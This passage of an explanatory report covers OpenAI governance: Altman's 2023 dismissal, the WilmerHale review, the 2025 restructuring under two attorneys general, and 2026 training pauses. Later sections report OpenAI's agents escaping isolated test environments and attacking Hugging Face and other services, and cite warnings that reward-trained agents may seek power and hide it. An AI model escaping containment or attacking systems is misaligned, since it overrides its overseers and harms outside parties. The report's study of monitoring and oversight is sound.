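Murati's testimony supports Sutskever's memo but is not independent evidence for it, because she was his main source. Her communications with Altman also became evidence at the trial. Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought that Murati's documents mostly confused her story. Murati supported the dismissal in private while talking with Altman about his possible return. She may have been playing both sides, or she may have believed the complaints and still thought OpenAI could not survive without him.

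Toner and McCauley added complaints from their own experience as directors. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. She said the directors had dismissed Altman over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, not a single incident. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She described "repeated crisis events" arising from his conduct and said others at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty.

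These complaints mattered more at OpenAI than they might have elsewhere. Lopatto, who watched Toner's recorded testimony, noted that Toner described making AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. Directors therefore have to rely on what executives tell them about a model, and if they doubt the chief executive's word, they also have to doubt the safety reports that reach them through him.

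By the time of the trial, both Sutskever and Murati had started AI companies. In November 2026, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), Altman said that people who leave to build rival laboratories "only trust themselves" with the technology. He did not name anyone. Sutskever and Murati's rivalry with Altman is a reason for caution about their testimony, but Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, before he founded his company. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him reason to be gentler about the company than he was.

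### The WilmerHale review and Altman's account

The new board assigned the promised review to a committee of Taylor and Summers. On 8 December they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. It also found that the directors had accurately described their reasons in their public statement. It said they had believed that removing Altman would ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

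The review was more critical of the process. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. This is hard to reconcile with their announcement, in which they had described "a deliberative review process". Sutskever had listed people in his memo whom the directors might want to interview, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had spoken to them. He agreed in his deposition that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

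WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means the board was allowed to remove him but did not have to, and it leaves open whether removing him was the better choice. Good Morning America reported a different conclusion, telling its audience that the review had found the removal unwarranted.

Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith. But he and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that had brought Altman back, and a finding that Altman should have gone would have called that settlement into question. This is a weakness in how OpenAI set up the review, not evidence that the two men influenced its result. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI released a summary instead of the underlying evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how WilmerHale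 weighed the individual allegations.

The distinction between trust and safety is also less clear than the summary suggests. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about both Altman's honesty and whether the model needed a safety review. Schizer, assuming that Musk's lawyers had the facts right, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model later proved safe. So the directors could have seen honest reporting about safety as part of the mission even if WilmerHale is right that none of them thought a dangerous product was about to reach the public.

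In court on 12 May 2026, Altman criticised how the board had handled his removal and spoke of "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called himself honest and trustworthy, and said he had not been aware of some of the accusations. WilmerHale found that the directors gave him no opportunity to answer, which supports him on that last point. A misunderstanding might explain any one of the incidents, but it is a less convincing explanation for complaints from two senior executives and several directors about different events.

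After the review, Altman returned to the board. Giving up his seat had been one of his few visible concessions in November, and he was off the board for less than four months. Three new directors joined at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

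### Why the votes were not enough

The board had an undisputed right to choose the chief executive, but it did not control the people or resources OpenAI needed to operate. Employees could resign. Microsoft supplied the computing power and most of the capital, and its existing licence to OpenAI's technology would have helped any team that moved to Microsoft continue its work.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign much more believable, because researchers could now move together, with Altman, to a company that already had money and computers. Before the offer, they would have had to find new employers separately or raise billions of dollars for a new company that had no computers.

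Invented scores can illustrate how the staff's threat to leave changed the directors' choice. Suppose a director scores each outcome by how well it serves the mission: 80 for a stable OpenAI under a new chief executive, 50 for OpenAI under Altman, and 20 for an OpenAI whose staff have gone to Microsoft. On 17 November the directors expected a smooth transition, so they were comparing 80 with 50. Once the staff threatened to leave, refusing to reinstate Altman had an expected score of 80 − 60*q*, where *q* is the probability that they would go. Refusing is better than reinstating him only if *q* is below one half. Few directors could have been confident that it was, because nearly every employee had signed the letter and jobs were available at Microsoft.

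Toner's remark about the destruction of the company fits on the same scale. A director who thought that OpenAI under Altman was worse than no OpenAI could have ignored the threat. A nonprofit board may in principle reach that conclusion, but an ordinary company's board would find it very hard to defend. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which it would be right, but he was certain that this was not one of them. OpenAI's collapse would also not have stopped the research, because the staff were proposing to continue it at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them.

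OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. They held units in the for-profit company that worked much like shares and entitled them to part of its profits. When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy some of these units from employees at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale offered many employees a chance to turn large paper gains into cash.

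An employee might hold units worth $3 million at that price. If Altman returns, she can sell some and keep the rest. If he doesn't and most of her colleagues follow him, the sale will probably fail, and her units might be worth $300,000. She could therefore lose $2.7 million if he stays away, even if she believes the board's complaint in full. Signing the letter carries little risk for her, because she won't have to carry out the threat if it succeeds, and the Microsoft job limits her loss if it fails.

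This does not show that employees signed for the money. Someone with the same units might have signed out of loyalty to Altman, out of anger at the board's silence, or because everyone nearby was signing. Sutskever, who also held equity, said he had not worried about losing it. In the November 2026 interview, Altman attributed the staff's support to having brought together people who shared a mission. He held no equity himself, a decision he now called a mistake because it had confused people.

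The three outside directors had no equity either. OpenAI had designed the board that way to keep financial interests from affecting their judgement, and this apparently worked. But it also meant that the people who voted to dismiss Altman would lose no money if OpenAI's value fell, while nearly everyone whose cooperation they needed would.

### A flawed structure, a botched dismissal or a justified revolt

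Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the dynamics behind the dismissal are still disputed three years later. The verdict in Musk's case, which was based on timing, did not resolve the dispute.

On one view, the directors did the job badly. They told the public almost nothing and gave even Microsoft no clear explanation. They picked an interim chief executive who was soon discussing Altman's return with him. Better-prepared directors would have interviewed the witnesses, briefed Microsoft and found a successor committed to staying.

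Each of those steps would have made Altman more likely to hear of the plan. Sutskever was convinced that Altman would then have found a way to end the discussions, and with only four votes, losing one director would have stopped the dismissal. That risk explains the lack of warning much better than the lack of explanation afterwards, when Altman already knew. The directors could have described two or three incidents on the Saturday without naming the people who had reported them.

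A fuller explanation might still have failed. Sutskever had written the memo and believed it, yet he signed the letter. By his account, he changed his position because he feared for the company, and he gave no sign that he had come to doubt his evidence. At the trial he still said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AGI, according to Republic World. Murati also knew the allegations in detail, and she too discussed Altman's return. If the two best-informed executives could not hold out against a threatened walkout, hundreds of employees who knew less would probably not have done so after reading a longer announcement.

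Sutskever's change of sides is the best evidence for a flaw in the structure. The charter gave the board power over a company whose employees could leave. But the walkout was already under way when he changed sides. If the board had explained its decision on Friday evening, fewer people might have joined the walkout, and he might never have had to choose between his complaint about Altman and the company's survival.

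Whether the revolt was justified depends on what the staff knew. They worked with Altman more closely than the outside directors did, and they were entitled to object when a board upended their company without giving reasons. But Sutskever had shown the memo to nobody else at OpenAI, except probably Murati, before sending it to the directors, so hardly any of the signatories had seen the allegations. Their signatures are good evidence of how the staff judged the board's conduct, but little evidence of whether Altman had misled the board.

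Better evidence could separate these explanations. Time-stamped signatures would show whether most employees signed before or after Microsoft made its offer, and comparing long-serving staff with recent recruits who held few units would help measure the influence of money. Microsoft's internal messages from that Friday and Saturday might show whether it would have accepted a new chief executive if the board had explained its decision. An investigator testing the allegations would need WilmerHale's interview notes and the accounts of the people Sutskever never contacted. Most of this material is private. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure.

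On the available evidence, the board's poor handling of the dismissal best explains why its position collapsed within four days, and OpenAI's structure let the staff and Microsoft overturn a valid vote. The claim that the staff were right about Altman has the least support, because neither they nor WilmerHale showed that the directors' main complaints were false.

In an interview recorded the day after the US elections of November 2026, Toner said that she would "of course" vote the same way again, and that the directors had known the dismissal would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) also reports her view that the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures and more people involved in decisions. The 2023 board already had the right to remove an executive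 it did not trust, so a new structure would also have to give directors independent information about the company and some assurance that it would keep its staff and computers after a dismissal.

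## OpenAI's restructuring and the conditions set by two attorneys general

A year after Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its for-profit company. It backed down in May 2025. In October, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, accepted a compromise.

### What investors wanted changed

From 2019, OpenAI sold investors units in a company whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI capped their returns and warned them that the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash. In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive without consulting investors.

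OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure. It adds that those who did invest had insisted that the structure change soon. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* points out that Bloomberg had reported the October 2024 round as oversubscribed. Both accounts can be true. The structure may have made raising money harder by keeping some investors away, even if others wanted to buy more than OpenAI would sell.

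Under the investors' conditions, the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt if the company did not convert. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, later put in $30 billion with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed.

### The first plan and the retreat of May 2025

Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would own shares reportedly worth about $30 billion but would have no more power than any other minority shareholder, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee.

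State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and two of them could have tried to block OpenAI's conversion. In Delaware, Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She had opened a review on 9 October 2024. In California, Rob Bonta supervised the charitable assets that OpenAI held there. OpenAI needed both to agree not to object.

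Former employees, Nobel laureates and more than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups opposed the plan, and Musk was suing to stop it. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office said she and Bonta had prompted the change, while OpenAI's lawyers also credited the board's own deliberation and talks with civic leaders. The attorneys general probably mattered most, because the other opponents could not delay the conversion just by objecting.

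OpenAI gave up less than the headlines suggested. The nonprofit would appoint and remove the company's directors, but they would balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the old agreement put the mission first. As Obsolete argued, the power to fire directors does not change what the law requires them to consider while they are in office. SoftBank's finance chief said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed". The consumer group Public Citizen still wanted both states to reject the plan, as it explained in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*.

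The two attorneys general then had months to ask for more. OpenAI could lose $10 billion from SoftBank if it didn't complete its conversion by the end of 2025, while the attorneys general faced no such deadline. Bonta and OpenAI signed a memorandum on 27 October. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the conversion. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

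### What the two states secured

Bonta's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Jennings summarised hers in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two sets of terms mostly match.

| | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation alone, as long as it holds its special Class N shares | The Foundation alone |
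| Duty in safety and security decisions | Consider only the mission | Consider only the mission |
| Safety and Security Committee | May halt releases; a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over company actions on safety | May halt releases |
| Directors who may not sit on the company's board | The committee's chair, and within a year "at least one current" Foundation director | The committee's chair, and at least one more Foundation director within a year |
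| Advance notice to the state | 21 days for a change of control, of mission or of the Foundation's special rights, or for moving a headquarters out of California | Advance notice of significant changes in governance |

The Foundation's power over appointments comes from its Class N shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with limited exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors.

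According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also dismiss the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal with its 26 per cent, the holders of about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to support it. Those holders still could not choose the replacement. The provision would therefore be hard to use now, but easier if the Foundation's stake shrank.

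The rule about safety decisions departs furthest from ordinary company law. When OpenAI's directors decide how long to test a model, they are not allowed to count lost sales as a loss to shareholders, but they might still count them as a loss to the mission. According to OpenAI's charter, the organisation must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, and its lawyers told Bonta that without more capital, competitors with no such mission would overtake it. A director who accepts that reasoning can vote to release a model early because the revenue will pay for the next one, and sincerely claim to have considered only the mission.

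Much also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. A decision to release a model plainly counts, but lobbying against a law that requires safety audits may not. If it doesn't, the directors can weigh shareholders' interests as usual. OpenAI has not published its interpretation.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model has passed the tests in OpenAI's safety framework. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the company's directors. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays.

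It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. The memorandum mentions only the power to halt releases, but the committee oversees development as well as deployment, so its approval right might extend to training. The answer depends on the Foundation's contract with the company and on a board resolution of 15 September 2024, neither of which OpenAI has published. Models can cause harm long before their release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

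The memorandum gives Bonta a right to information but no general right to examine models, safety tests or the minutes of a Foundation committee. Senior company executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of that committee twice a year. When OpenAI notifies him of a major change, he can demand the relevant facts and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto the change, though 21 days' notice may give him enough time to ask a court to stop it. The memorandum also requires the company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, which Delaware's law on public benefit corporations does not require.

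### What the Foundation owns

The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It had reportedly held only about 2 per cent before, but it had also been entitled to all profits above the investors' caps.

OpenAI never disclosed the total of those caps, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps would have let all unit holders, including the nonprofit with its 2 per cent, receive a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $20 billion under the old terms and $260 billion with a 26 per cent stake. If it paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1.02 trillion under the old terms and $520 billion under the new ones. The two arrangements would be worth the same to the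 nonprofit at a payout of about $1.32 trillion. The nonprofit thus gained in most ordinary outcomes but gave up money in the extreme ones, for which OpenAI had created the caps.

A warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later, returns some of that if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That would value the company at about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would get. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. Formally, the committee's members must ignore the warrant because they may consider only the mission, but they could see more money for the Foundation's charitable work as serving the mission.

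New share issues can dilute the stake. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued it at close to $200 billion in September 2026, less than 24 per cent of the $852 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in March. Stokel-Walker still gave the stake as 26 per cent in November.

### Nine directors on two boards

When OpenAI completed the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. By November 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors served on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment by critics of the restructuring. Four of those nine would have to leave the company's board for directors who serve only the Foundation to hold a majority of six. The memorandum bars only the chair of the Safety and Security Committee from the company's board, so the committee's other members may sit on both.

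A shared director has the same legal duty on both boards when deciding safety questions, which is to consider only the mission, but other decisions can create a conflict. For example, the memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and services it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Suppose the Foundation could use 100 of the company's engineers, at a cost of $100 million a year, to check the company's safety claims. The nine shared directors should, as Foundation directors, ask for the engineers if they would help the mission, but as company directors they should also consider the other shareholders, who would bear about three quarters of the cost. Because the same nine people sit on both boards, they can settle the question without the Foundation ever making a request.

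Directors' habits and loyalties may differ even where their duties match. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who also sit on the commercial board "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

There is a serious case for having directors serve on both boards. The board that dismissed Altman had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and Foundation directors who attend the company's meetings are less likely to be surprised. They can also act through the company's board, by postponing a product or questioning an executive, without dismissing anyone. A wholly separate board might have little to do between crises, and in a crisis it would know the business less well than the people it was overruling.

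A Foundation director can know what the company is doing without having a vote on its board. Kolter attends the company's board meetings as an observer, and so does Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in 2026. Directors who sit on both boards help the Foundation control the company only if they put the Foundation's purposes first when they vote on the company's board, and critics doubt that they do. The case for sharing directors is stronger for two or three than for nine.

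The memorandum's remedy is annual training, in which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers teach shared directors that their duties are to the mission and not to private interests.

### New directors in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI added two executives from banking and finance, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. It had filed confidentially for a share offering the month before, and their experience would be useful in preparing to list. According to Not For Private Gain, both men run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Customers have a commercial interest in getting better models soon, though this does not make either man unfit.

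Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board on 9 September. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He presented these figures as subjective beliefs, not model outputs.

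Christiano thought that AI systems might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would speed up further research, perhaps enough to produce superintelligent systems within six months. Developers train their agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He believed that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

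He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The documents that define his committee's powers are still secret, so outsiders can hardly judge the committee that way.

Christiano's appointment fulfilled Delaware's condition as Jennings summarised it, because the Foundation now had two directors who did not sit on the company's board. California's wording is less clear. It refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025 and so exclude a newcomer. It could equally mean anyone on the board when the year was up. The second reading fits the clause's purpose, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* treats the condition as met.

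### Critics grade the first year

In early September, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, for which it found little or no public evidence. It called three potentially breached: the commitments to consider only the mission in safety decisions, to provide the Foundation with resources, and to keep most company directors independent. It recorded no definite breaches.

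Not For Private Gain's best-supported complaint was about staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain also found no sign that anyone worked full time for the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee's part-time directors seemed to depend on the company for facts and analysis. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

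The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the settlement, was harsher. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for the Foundation's control but not their intent. It described Christiano's appointment as last-minute, though he joined seven weeks before the deadline.

Some of its other charges go beyond the memorandum. It states that the Foundation must properly staff the Safety and Security Committee, but the clause obliges the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably requires and doesn't mention the committee. The critics also accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. The memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so new wording elsewhere would not breach the memorandum, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over roughly two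 years, beginning before the settlement. That is a fair reason for concern, but no clause required OpenAI to keep the teams.

The report card is more persuasive on private interests. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company that OpenAI's founders had considered buying in 2017. Altman, Brockman and OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Taylor runs a company that is a business partner of OpenAI.

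These deals show that a director who owns no OpenAI shares can still profit from what OpenAI buys, though the deals may have been good for OpenAI and conflicted directors may have stayed out of the decisions. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to have no interest that could compromise their judgement, and lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

### California's lawsuit

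Bonta kept his ordinary powers after the memorandum, and he used them after the Hugging Face attack. He opened an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had answered his demands with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, a year of scheduled meetings had not given him the safety information he wanted.

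Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His claims, for public nuisance and unfair business practices, do not depend on the nonprofit's special status. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

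### The delayed share offering

On the day of the settlement, Altman called a stock-market listing "the most likely path" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without choosing a date (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out listing that year because of the company's work on safety (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). Brockman said in November that he expected OpenAI to be ready in 2027.

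By then, OpenAI faced financial obstacles as well as safety concerns. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). In early December OpenAI was still trying to complete a private funding round, which it had cut from $30 billion to up to $20 billion. finanzen.at's *OpenAI-IPO auf wackligem Fundament* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the new target for the listing.

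The Foundation's right to appoint directors depends on its Class N shares, so a listing alone would not end that right, but it would probably dilute the Foundation's other holdings. If new shares made up a tenth of the enlarged company, a 26 per cent stake would fall to 23.4 per cent. Removing a director whom the Foundation supported would then take the votes of 87 per cent of the remaining shares, down from 90. Investors might also press the Foundation to give up some of its special rights in return for a higher share price. The Foundation's board could agree after giving Bonta 21 days' notice, and nine of the 11 people voting would also be directors of the company selling the shares.

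## How OpenAI decided to pause, release and shelve models in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but under OpenAI's rules, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the initial decision. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, released GPT-6 Astra and shelved the follow-up, GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model with the top danger rating for hacking ability.

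### The decision chain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety document, covers three areas in which a model could do severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that makes AI improve faster. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. If the model would create an unprecedented danger, it reaches Critical, and OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

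Staff test each new frontier model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper tests, including by outside experts. It then reviews a report on the planned safeguards, which must address both malicious users and a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger ones.

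But the group only advises. The chief executive or his delegate makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk. He also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. He can decide without the group, because OpenAI wrote that it does not have the ability to "filibuster". The group therefore has no veto. The chief executive can release a model without any other manager's consent, and he can stop one that the group considers safe.

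The board is the last level of review. Its committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. How useful these powers are depends on when the committee learns of a decision. If the advisory group asks on Monday for two more weeks of tests, the chief executive approves the release on Tuesday, and OpenAI launches the model on Thursday, the committee has two days to find out and intervene. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" but sets no deadline for telling it that the chief executive has overruled the group. The Foundation's unpublished contract with the company may set one.

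The chief executive can also change the rules, after hearing the group's advice. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI must present any material changes in this document to the committee and publish them within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework has no such requirement for its own changes, although it still governs release decisions and "remains the foundation" of the company's approach, according to OpenAI (2026).

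One clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The chief executive would again make the final decision, at a time when he would be under the most commercial pressure.

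### Computing power and safety teams before the pauses

OpenAI had made an earlier safety promise in July 2023, when it created a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for graphics processors and that its allocation never came close to the promised share. Sutskever and Leike left that month, with Leike writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

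Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team was due only 20 per cent of the computing power the company had in July 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, that amount would be 2 per cent of it, and the promise would have lost much of its value. The promise was a public announcement, not a contract, so the team couldn't enforce it against executives who preferred to use the chips for products.

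The people overseeing dangerous capabilities at OpenAI changed often. OpenAI reassigned its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024, and two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over his duties. Weng then left the company and Quiñonero Candela moved to recruiting, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By December 2025 OpenAI was advertising the vacant post at $550,000 a year plus equity.

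Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026, soon after the release of GPT-5.6. He had worked there since 2021. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, the safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, and OpenAI is keeping the post of head of preparedness. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the reorganization would give safety engineers a say much earlier, in model development, product design and launch decisions.

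Chen's reason is serious, because a safety team that first sees a model when it is finished can delay it but can hardly change how researchers trained it. But safety staff now answer to a research organisation that wants its models finished. They may settle disagreements with research lower down that a separate safety department could take straight to the chief executive, and neither he nor the committee would hear of them.

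### The August pauses

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites several days of internal tests and expert opinions. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

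Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, but the framework is stricter. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI has two possible defences. It had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and the halt need last only until it specifies those safeguards and controls, which could take a day. But OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August it was still promising a revision, and two weeks later it rated Astra against its 2025 threshold.

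In July and again in September, OpenAI's agents escaped from environments meant to isolate them. In July they also broke into Hugging Face and four other online services. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI announced both decisions on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

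The statement did not identify who made the decision or mention the committee. Altman defended the decision on X, writing that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities were outpacing safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that Astra was misaligned. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both could be true if the extra training corrected a problem that staff had found in August, but OpenAI has not described an earlier version of the model in enough detail to tell.

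OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At an annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI takes in $15 million in less than three hours. The delay was probably much more expensive, because a frontier developer earns most from a model before its competitors catch up. OpenAI also slowed down without its rivals committing to do the same. Four days before the announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

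OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If OpenAI has 10,000 chips and monitors the output of 1,000 of them, the monitoring takes about 200 more, or 2 per cent of the total. Unlike the superalignment allocation, the computing power used for monitoring grows roughly in proportion to the work it covers.

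The new procedure also moved the decision to pause individual runs and tests down the hierarchy. When the system raises a top-priority alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they do not have to persuade the chief executive first. This rule does not affect who decides on a release.

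OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it did so after introducing new safety and security requirements, while continuing to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI did not say who had approved the restart, or publish the requirements in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the run met them.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

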